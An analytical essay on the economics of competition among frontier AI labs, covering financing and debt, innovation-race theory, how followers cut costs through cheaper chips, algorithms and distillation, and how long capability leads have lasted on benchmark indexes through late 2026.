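Investors let a lab spend money that its models haven't earned yet. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time of its filing and still had $131 billion. Its stock-market listing in November 2026 raised a record $81.3 billion more, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The $131 billion and the listing proceeds would together pay for more than five years of compute at the third quarter's rate. But if the compute bill kept growing fourfold a year, the money would last only about a year and a half without revenue.

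Labs can also borrow, or have others borrow for them. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Most of the debt pays for Google's TPU chips, and the arrangement works in stages:

1. A company set up for the purpose borrows $34.5 billion from investors and buys the chips.
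2. Anthropic leases the chips for five years, and its payments repay the debt.
3. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip company Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips.
4. Broadcom then covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt.

Investors charged 5.75% on most of the protected debt and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection. Part of the difference arises because the unprotected lenders are repaid last. They still lent against Anthropic's promise and the resale value of the chips. Another $15.2 billion of debt pays for five data centres, for which Google covers part of the risk. Google competes with Anthropic in selling frontier models, but it also gains when Anthropic uses its chips.

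More than one lab can get this kind of finance. Broadcom and its partners want to support over 20 gigawatts of computing systems this way through 2028, for OpenAI as well as Anthropic. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion while Anthropic aimed to list at $1.4 trillion. So investors valued the two companies almost equally, although one was roughly covering its costs and the other was losing more than $10 billion a quarter.

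Because labs can raise outside capital, their ability to pay for the next generation depends less on having won the last one. Only the extra money that investors offer a lab because it is ahead counts as carry-over.

The money also creates new obligations. *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts the company's commitments at $900.9 billion by November 2026, with $451.6 billion due before the end of 2030. That averages about $106 billion a year, more than the $81 billion in annual revenue implied by October's sales. Customers have made no matching commitment. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites the company's warning that it charges mostly by usage and that long-term contracts don't cover much of its revenue. Five customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A leader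 that loses its place for a year could still owe the money it committed while it was ahead.

Google can pay for training from a different source, the advertising and cloud computing businesses of its parent company, Alphabet. But in June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they too would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep expanding.

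### Whether a leader wants the next model enough

A lab that can raise the money still has to decide that the next model is worth it. Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) gives a reason why a leader might decide against it. A monopolist that improves its product gains less than a newcomer would, because the new profits replace profits it was already earning. Economists call this the replacement effect.

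Suppose a leader's current model earns $3 billion a year, and a better one would earn $5 billion for a lab without serious rivals. If an entrant builds the better model and the old one still sells, the entrant earns $2.5 billion and the leader $1.5 billion. Together they earn less than one lab would alone, because competition lowers prices. The most each lab should pay for a year with the new model depends on what happens if the leader doesn't build it.

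| If the leader doesn't build the new model | Leader's profit without it | Leader's gain from building it | Entrant's gain from building it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else will either | $3 billion | $2 billion | $2.5 billion |
| An entrant will, and the old model still sells | $1.5 billion | $3.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| An entrant will, and the old model becomes worthless | Nothing | $5 billion | $5 billion |

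Arrow's argument applies to the top row, where the monopolist can keep its old profits by doing nothing. A leading AI lab that does nothing soon loses sales to rivals' newer models, as happened on OpenRouter, so the replacement effect is probably weak in AI.

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery analysed the case in the middle row in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982). In their model, firms bid for a new technology, and the highest bidder is certain to get it. The leader can outbid the entrant because it is defending a monopoly, which is worth more than the combined profits of two competitors. It might even pay for a patent it never uses to keep a competitor out. This advantage disappears in the bottom row, where whichever firm wins has the market to itself.

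Their result depends on a patent stopping other firms from using an invention, but training the best model doesn't stop a rival from training one just as good. A leading lab would have to shut out several rivals at once in every generation. Pre-emption makes more sense for scarce inputs such as chips and power, because capacity in a given year is limited and a lab that reserves it early leaves less for others. Anthropic's long commitments may have this effect, although the company says it made them to replace expensive short-term capacity.

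Gilbert and Newbery also assumed that research spending guarantees a result. Jennifer Reinganum dropped this assumption in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1983). In her model, spending more on research only raises a firm's chance of success at each moment. The leader keeps earning its old profits until some firm succeeds, so its own research can end those profits sooner.

In the bottom row, an entrant that makes the breakthrough a month sooner gains a month of the new profits, worth about $420 million. The leader gains only about $170 million from the same speed-up, because it gives up $250 million from its old model. Both have equally strong reasons to avoid losing the race, but the entrant gains more from speed, so it spends more and is more likely to win. Reinganum proved this for innovations that make the old product worthless or nearly so. With smaller improvements,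 the leader's wish to avoid competition can outweigh the replacement effect.

The uncertainty in Reinganum's model fits AI research well, since labs can't be sure that an expensive experiment or training run will succeed. Other features fit less well. In the model, the leader keeps its full profits until the breakthrough, whereas a frontier AI model loses sales gradually to many small improvements. The leading lab also has several strong rivals, so it is unlikely to prolong its old profits by moving slowly.

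The leaders show no clear sign of complacency. Anthropic first passed OpenAI in quarterly revenue in the second quarter of 2026. In the next quarter, Anthropic's compute costs rose from 48% to 58% of revenue, TMTPost reports. Higher prices and customer demand explain some of the increase, so it doesn't reliably measure how much Anthropic wanted to build its next model.

These theories treat the new product as a single prize, but a lab that wins one generation may also gain an advantage in the next. A leader that expects much of its lead to carry over should be willing to spend more than this year's profits justify, and investors who agree should be willing to fund it. If leads reset with each generation, that spending is much harder to justify.

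### When a follower can leapfrog

Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that even a small lead can make a rival drop out of a race. Suppose two firms each need a year of work to win a patent, one has a month's head start, and luck plays no part. If each can see what the other is doing, the leader can match any extra effort and stay ahead. The follower knows it will lose, so it gives up at once to save its money. The leader can then slow down to the pace that suits it best. In the simplest version, a head start of one day would have the same effect.

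The result changes if the follower can get ahead before the leader can respond. Fudenberg and colleagues described two ways this could happen. The follower might work harder in secret, and the leader might find out too late. Or the race might have several stages with some luck in each, so an early discovery can put the follower ahead. A follower that can leapfrog has a reason to keep spending, and the leader then has to keep spending too. Competition is fiercest when the firms are close together. If the gap becomes too large for one lucky step to close, the follower may still give up.

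Both conditions hold for AI labs to some extent. Analysts can estimate how much compute a lab is buying, but the lab keeps its methods and experimental results mostly secret until a release, and often afterwards. A leader that learns of a rival's better model only at launch may need months to respond. Research also involves luck. These conditions favour leapfrogging, although a leader with far more compute could still be hard to catch.

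AI also differs from a patent race because a lab that finishes second can still sell its model at a lower price, specialise, and try again in the next generation. Followers therefore have less reason to drop out than the theory suggests, provided someone pays for their next attempt.

### Why only a few labs can keep up

The longer-run question is how many labs can afford to continue. A sunk cost is money a firm can't recover if it leaves the market. John Sutton, in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), distinguished sunk costs that technology sets from those that firms choose. If every firm needs one factory of a given size, a growing market has room for more firms. But firms may also compete by spending on research or advertising that makes customers prefer their product. Winning customers this way is worth more in a larger market, so firms spend more on it. Sutton called this spending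 an endogenous sunk cost because it results from competition.

A simple model shows the difference. Customers spend a fixed total *S*, and *N* identical firms each decide how much to supply. Before fixed costs, each firm earns:

profit = *S* ÷ *N*²

With *S* at $16 billion and a fixed cost of $1 billion, four firms can each just cover their costs, and a fifth would make all of them lose money. If the market grows to $100 billion and the fixed cost stays the same, it has room for ten. But if competition drives the fixed cost up in step with the market, to $6.25 billion, there is still room for only four.

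This is a version of the Cournot model, which Amodei mentioned to Patel when explaining why he doesn't expect profits to disappear. With *N* firms, the margin over running costs is 1 ÷ *N*, so three firms would have a margin of 33% and four would have 25%. Amodei expects three or perhaps four leading labs, as in cloud computing. A newcomer might need $100 billion and staff as skilled as the existing labs', and its arrival would reduce the profits it hoped to share.

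Much of Sutton's theory fits AI labs. They can't recover what they spend on failed experiments or a superseded model, and many customers move to better models. Chips are less of a sunk cost, since a lab can resell or rent out the ones it owns. Sutton's mechanism would also weaken if many customers settled for a cheaper model that was good enough, or if labs served different needs. Amodei says Claude, GPT and Gemini are good at different things, even at different types of coding. This specialisation could leave room for more labs than the simple economic model allows.

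Sutton's theory predicts how many firms survive, but not which one leads. Rising costs can keep newcomers out while the established labs continue to overtake one another, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done in revenue. The theory also assumes that each firm must pay for its own quality. If followers can get much of the leader's quality for a fraction of the cost, rising spending protects even the leading group less than these numbers suggest.

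## Why followers reach the same capability for less

A follower usually pays less than the leader did to reach the same capability. By the time it tries to match the leader's model, chips are cheaper and training methods are better. It may also have learned some of the leader's techniques, and it can train on the outputs of the leader's model, which is called distillation.

Each of these savings narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader.

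### The falling price of use

The best-known figure for falling AI costs is about using models, not training them. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Their article, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarizes research for Epoch AI in which they tracked the cheapest way to reach various scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for $0.0004 a question.

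The decline in that example is much faster than average because costs fall most quickly just after a model first reaches a score. They fall about 75-fold a year at first, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that labs can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competition removes it. Part of the decline may therefore be in profit margins. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to separate these effects by looking only at open-weight models and allowing for cheaper hardware, and attributes a gain of about threefold a year to better algorithms.

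A lab can also spend more on training to lower its running costs, by training a small model for unusually long until it performs well. Patel and Han (2026) say in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* that frontier models use up to 100 times as much data for their size as would be best if training compute were the only concern.

Customers may not see the full decline either. Zhu (2026) found in *The Price of Intelligence* that the price per token, adjusted for model quality, was falling by about half each year in 2025 and 2026, but the price per completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models use so many more tokens.

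The frontier labs' own models are also getting cheaper to run at any given level of performance. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that this makes open-weight models less of a threat than they appear. In the GPQA example, OpenAI made both the expensive model and the cheap one.

### Cheaper chips

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports that the compute a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. At that rate, a follower that repeated a leader's training run two years later would pay about 44% of the original price, even if it had learned nothing new. The discount may be smaller during a shortage, such as the one that made Anthropic's short-term capacity expensive in 2026.

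This saving doesn't favour followers, because the leader can buy the new chips too. The leader may get more of them by reserving scarce capacity early. Chinese labs also face export controls that limit which chips they can buy. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 estimate that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

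### Better algorithms and data

Training methods have improved faster than chips. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, from 231 language models, that the pretraining compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which uses this estimate, gives a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Halving every 8.4 months is equivalent to an efficiency gain of about 2.7-fold a year.

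Estimates that include post-training are higher and less certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80% credible interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold. The range is wide partly because labs often don't publish their training compute, and because models max out most benchmarks before there is enough data to show a long trend.

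The table shows what these rates would mean for a follower trying to match a model whose final training run cost $1 billion, if chips also improve 1.5-fold a year.

| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Cost after 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | $577 million | $333 million | $111 million |
| 3× | $471 million | $222 million | $49 million |
| 10× | $258 million | $67 million | $4 million |

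Much of the gain in pretraining seems to come from data. Patel and Han trained small models using published model designs and public data sets from each year between 2019 and 2025. In runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better designs 3.7-fold. The combined gain was 1.57-fold a year, well below Ho's estimate. Patel and Han think their runs were too small to show the full value of the newer designs, which often mattered because they made much larger runs possible.

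Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, go further and argue that most of the measured progress appears only at large scale. They took improvements out of a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements had cut compute by less than a factor of two. They also compared transformers with LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one.

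Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to the size of a typical notable training run in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. At that scale, they could account for a 3,360-fold efficiency gain since 2012, compared with less than 100-fold in small runs. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the larger gain came from switching to transformers and better balancing model size and data, both of which save more compute as runs get bigger.

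If this is right, a leader with more compute gets more out of the same published idea than its followers do. Followers may also overlook some good ideas because they seem unimpressive in small experiments. But the largest transformer in the study had only 29 million weights, so applying the result to leading labs' models is a very long extrapolation. The finding also means that past rates may overstate how much followers can save today. A follower matching last year's transformer gains nothing from the switch to transformers, because the leader had already switched.

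*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* found that the compute major developers needed to reach a low score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold over about two years. Shared progress and company-specific techniques contributed about equally, so other labs could freely use only part of the gain. At the frontier, however, larger training runs could account for the entire improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5.

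### Copied knowledge

A follower can learn a method from a paper, a new employee or industry gossip, or work it out from how a model behaves. Knowing that something is possible also helps, because researchers can then concentrate on it.

Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, a small academic team that knew only the outline of its design had built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, with about half the compute. RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy, scoring 80.3% on one measure to AlphaFold 2's 90.2%.

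Epoch AI has no direct estimate of how much compute an AI lab saves by copying. It cites a study of firms in general, in which a 10% rise in research spending by others working on similar technology raised a firm's market value by 2–3%. Copying could save a lot of compute, but judging by Denain and Wu's figures, MiniMax and Z.ai couldn't skip most of their own experiments.

Leaders also learn from followers. DeepSeek has published several new techniques, including GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, and larger labs are free to use them. Researchers move in both directions, though the leading American labs can offer more money. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Followers probably gain somewhat more from copying, since they have more to learn, but the leader's access to outside ideas reduces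 that advantage.

### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024 (date from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities over past year*). DeepSeek released R1 about four months later, in January 2025, and came close to o1 on some benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a tenth of the estimated 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. The o1 figure is speculative and assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for post-training.

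General progress in training methods could explain part of the difference in FLOP, but cheaper chips can't. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and V3, whose base model DeepSeek used for R1, came out about seven months later. Over seven months, training efficiency would improve 1.9-fold at a rate of threefold a year, or 3.8-fold at tenfold a year. That leaves a factor of roughly 2.6 to 5 unexplained. Copied knowledge, distillation, DeepSeek's own skill and errors in the estimate for o1 may all account for some of it.

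DeepSeek doesn't seem to have been unusually efficient in general. The "Secret Sauce" study, which excluded reasoning models, estimated that DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did. That was the lowest figure among the ten major developers, though the estimate is imprecise.

The most widely quoted cost for DeepSeek's work, about $5.6 million, comes from the company's technical report on V3. It covers only the chip time for V3's final training run, priced at a rental rate of $2 per chip-hour. It excludes earlier research and experiments, staff, data, hardware purchases and the reinforcement learning that produced R1. If the final run took 10–23% of R&D compute, as at the companies Denain and Wu studied, compute for the whole programme would have cost $24 million to $56 million.

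A fair comparison is between one final training run and another. At 30% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, Denain and Wu's formula gives about $7.5 million for R1 and $75 million for o1. Comparing DeepSeek's $5.6 million with the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024 gives a ratio of almost 900, but most of that difference arises because the first figure covers a single training run and the second a whole research programme.

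### What distillation can transfer

In the original form of distillation, the student model learns from the probabilities the teacher gives every possible next token. If a sentence begins "The bridge closed because of the", the teacher might give "flood" a probability of 40%, "storm" 30% and "parade" 5%, whereas ordinary text shows only the word its writer chose. Outsiders usually see only the teacher's finished answers, but these can still save the student a lot of work. For example, a worked solution to a math problem shows steps that the student would otherwise have to find by trial and error.

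DeepSeek used R1 to produce 800,000 examples, about 4 billion tokens, and trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on them. The table gives their scores on AIME (a mathematics competition), MATH (a collection of mathematics problems) and GPQA Diamond.

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
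| Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came within ten percentage points of R1 on all three tests. The smallest kept most of R1's score on MATH but did far worse on the harder competition problems. Because R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, the students were smaller relative to it than they appear in the table. However, their total cost includes what Alibaba had already paid to pretrain them.

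Epoch AI estimates that distillation let the Qwen models reach their GPQA scores with several times less pretraining compute than they would otherwise have needed, and their MATH scores with at least a hundred times less. For a model that has to be good at many things, Epoch AI expects only a several-fold saving. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only part of Olmo 3's training, so distillation alone may have saved less.

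Distilled models tend to be weaker at recalling facts, and they may do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use. A follower that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of task probably still has to build practice tasks and run its own reinforcement learning.

Leaders also use distillation, mainly to make cheaper versions of their own models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the roughly threefold yearly gain in running efficiency to distillation. But only followers can learn from a rival's better model.

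### Anthropic's accusation

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of distilling Claude. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) alleges that the labs had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the labs used resellers to get around this.

| Lab | Exchanges alleged | Main targets |
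|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, and politically acceptable replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic says it identified the labs from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. It also says that when it released a new Claude model while monitoring MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The three labs had not responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

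Anthropic competes with these labs and supports export controls on chips to China, so it has an interest in attributing their progress to copying. It described its evidence but didn't publish the underlying records. The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the labs' models improved.

The volume attributed to MiniMax is large enough to matter. Epoch AI estimates that 10 million exchanges could contain about 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to train the Qwen models. At $25 per million output tokens, the price of Claude Opus 4.7, those tokens would cost $2.5 million, less than 2% of what MiniMax spent on R&D compute in a year. By the same estimate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would contain about 1.5 billion tokens, which is probably too little to explain much of its progress, although even a small number of graded answers can be useful in reinforcement learning.

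### Competing with a tenth of the compute

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. In April 2026 Epoch AI concluded that labs with such a disadvantage probably couldn't make up for it by being more efficient.

Followers could reach the same capability for less by finding better methods faster than the leaders. A lab with little compute has good reason to look for savings, and it can take risks that would be too expensive in a very large run. But testing whether an idea works at scale takes a lot of compute, and the richest labs can probably hire the best researchers. Many of the most important advances, including reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google.

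Copying the leaders' methods helps, but the leaders can copy too. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might still need three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept improving. Epoch AI therefore sees distillation as the most promising route for a lab with little compute. It guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it.

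The best counterargument is how quickly followers have matched older models. Scher (2025), in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, studied models released between 2023 and 2025 and tracked the least training compute any model had needed to reach each level of capability. That amount fell by a median of 16-fold a year, or about 60-fold by a weighted average. These rates include the effects of distillation and copied methods. At these rates, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute could match the leader's current model in seven to ten months.

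The estimates are uncertain. The rates for individual capability levels ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, and some depended on only two or three models. A critic replying to the post argued that xAI's Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B had used unusually large amounts of compute for their ability, which would exaggerate later savings. When Scher removed both, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. Newer models may also be better tuned to benchmarks, and reasoning models save training compute partly by using more during inference. Scher forecast a 20-fold rate for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

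Both conclusions could be true, because Scher measured how quickly followers match old models and Epoch AI asked whether they can match new ones. But Epoch AI may be too pessimistic if several modest advantages combine. Suppose distillation gave a follower a threefold saving that the leader couldn't use, and copied knowledge gave it another threefold saving. The combined ninefold saving would almost close a tenfold gap. But savings don't always multiply like this. When Gundlach and colleagues combined improvements that should have produced a 21.7-fold saving, the actual saving was 7.9-fold.

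### Why overtaking is harder

A follower's cost advantage shrinks as it approaches the frontier. A lab that is far behind can adopt many proven methods and learn from a much stronger model. Once it has nearly caught up, it has fewer methods left to copy, and the stronger model's answers are only slightly better than its own. To advance further, it has to pay for its own search for new methods.

The leader is also moving. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that effective compute, which combines the amount of compute with the efficiency of its use, grows about tenfold a year. If so, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods stays about a year behind. An efficiency gain that only the follower can use would shorten that delay:

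| Gain available only to the follower | Remaining gap in effective compute | Time behind the leader |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10× | 12 months |
| 3× | 3.3× | 6 months |
| 5× | 2× | 4 months |
| 10× | None | 0 |

Distillation alone is unlikely to have produced the result in the last row, because the follower has to wait until it can use the leader's new model, then collect the outputs and train on them.

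The leader's closest rivals face less than a tenfold gap, though. When two labs have compute budgets as similar as OpenAI's and Anthropic's in 2026, the follower could erase a capability lead just by copying the leader's knowledge. Epoch AI repeats an unconfirmed account that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning technique within about two weeks of o1's announcement. A rival that catches up this way can then take the lead with one better idea or a somewhat larger training run.

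The third premise of the reset argument therefore hurts a leader most when its rivals can match its spending. Labs with far less compute can still win customers satisfied with last year's best model, but they are much less likely to overtake the leader.

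## How long leads have lasted since 2023

GPT-4 was the best available language model for almost a year after OpenAI released it in March 2023. When Epoch AI compared models in June 2026, it found that no later model had led for even 100 days. Seventeen models had taken the top place, and they typically kept it for about seven weeks. The new leader often came from the same lab as the model it replaced, so these short leads support the reset argument less strongly than they seem to.

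### Measuring a lag

The usual way to measure a follower's lag is to compare when the leader and the follower reached the same score on a common scale. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first scored as high as an open-weight model to when the open-weight model's weights became public. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the lag was 64 days, measured from when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score.

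By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, only because Moonshot had released nothing better in the meantime. A follower that releases a model every 90 days, and is 64 days behind at each release, is 109 days behind on average. Studies that measure the lag only on release days therefore report shorter lags than studies that average over time.

A single benchmark can't support such comparisons for long, because models soon answer nearly everything correctly. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines more than 50 benchmarks. Epoch AI fits all the results together, giving each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. In simplified form:

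expected benchmark result = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 150 would score 50%, one at 160 would score 88%, and one at 170 would score 98%. The second ten-point gain in capability adds only ten percentage points to the score, so harder benchmarks are needed to distinguish the best models.

Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, one point equals about 26 days of progress at the frontier.

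Another scale is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data to estimate that open-weight models were 4.4 months behind closed ones. The length of task closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so the best closed model could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight model could (2 to the power of 4.4 ÷ 5.5).

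### What distorts the comparison

Release dates can hide how far ahead a lab is. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public 218 days after it finished training the model. If every lab waited equally long, the gaps between release dates would match the gaps between the dates training finished. But if the leader spends more time on safety tests, followers look closer than they are.

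The comparison leaves out some strong models, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, which has no score on Epoch AI's general index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give it 165 on a version of the index that covers only cybersecurity, compared with 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from the same month. Anthropic may therefore have had the strongest model that spring, even though OpenAI led on the general index.

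Small revisions to the scores can also change a lag considerably. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when it adds models or benchmarks. In one version, Meta's Muse Spark (April 2026) scored 154.6, a score that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had passed 118 days earlier. In another, it scored 155.1, and the first models to score higher had come out only 62 days earlier.

Two models with the same score aren't necessarily equally capable. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 169. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI's newer method gave Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Opus 5.5, and a 99% chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1, which scored 166.

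Developers can also train models for well-known benchmarks, for example by building practice tasks that closely resemble them. *How far behind are open models?* found that open-weight models were 4–6 months behind on nine public benchmarks and 8–10 months behind on eight with private questions. Cloutier and colleagues similarly caution that, although Kimi K3 outscored Claude Fable 5 on their chosen tests, they still preferred Fable for daily use.

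Estimates of how far a model trails the leaders can differ by half a year depending on the index used. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, puts DeepSeek V4 Pro 2.2 months behind the closed models. On Epoch AI's index, V4 Pro scored slightly below GPT-5, which was then more than eight months old.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities most useful in AI research are becoming harder to measure as models improve. A top score also doesn't guarantee that a model can do a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard expected of employees.

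### Who led, and for how long

The next table groups consecutive leading models on Epoch AI's index by lab. It leaves out part of spring 2024, when at least one other model led between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rows up to June 2026 use Epoch AI's dates and scores from that summer. The later rows draw on Mantell and Stewart, Bogaart and colleagues, and Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

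| Lead began | Leading models | Lab | Days until another lab led |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 352 |
| 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 58 at most |
| 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 84 |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini, o1 | OpenAI | 194 |
| Late March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | About 22 |
| 16 April 2025 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 216 |
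| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 23 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | About 180 |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, almost level | Anthropic and OpenAI | No clear leader |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | Under 30 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Under 70 |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Unsettled, as GPT-6.2 Astra followed later that month |

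Between 12 September 2024 and 9 June 2026, an OpenAI model led for about 590 of the 635 days. Google took the lead twice, for about three weeks each time. In Epoch AI's other version of the scores, Google also led for two weeks in early 2026 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which hardly changes OpenAI's total.

OpenAI's individual models stayed ahead of rivals for much less time. Other labs passed GPT-5 after 103 days, GPT-5.2 Pro after 56 days and GPT-5.4 Pro after 84 days. OpenAI often kept first place because it had already released a better model. The median lead of seven weeks therefore reflects how often labs release models as much as how quickly rivals catch up. Cloutier and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic together released a model every 51 days on average in the period that began in late 2025, down from every 120 days in the previous period and every 213 days before that.

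OpenAI also benefits when the comparison includes its Pro models, which use more computing on each answer. Several of its leads depend on them. Without them, Fable 5 would have been the clear leader in June 2026, with 161.0 points to GPT-5.5's 158.6. ProPakistani reported that month that Epoch AI had Fable 5 one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, Anthropic's first lead in over a year, but Epoch AI's revised scores put GPT-5.5 Pro 0.3 points ahead.

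The lead then changed hands faster, passing from Anthropic to OpenAI and back between September and November 2026. Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record, set by Astra. At the recent rate of progress, a gain that size would have taken more than four months, but OpenAI released another competing model within weeks.

Which model leads depends on the measure. When Astra took the overall lead in September 2026, Lee still put Fable 5.1 three points ahead on software engineering. In late November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) compared the newest models on 206 difficult tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 19.3%, Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%, and Google's best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, fifth with 10.9%. Safety filters blocked some models from attempting certain tasks, but OpenAI still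 led when Kan and colleagues excluded the affected fields. On 3 December, however, Fable 5.2 had the highest score on the Artificial Analysis index that Raschka uses.

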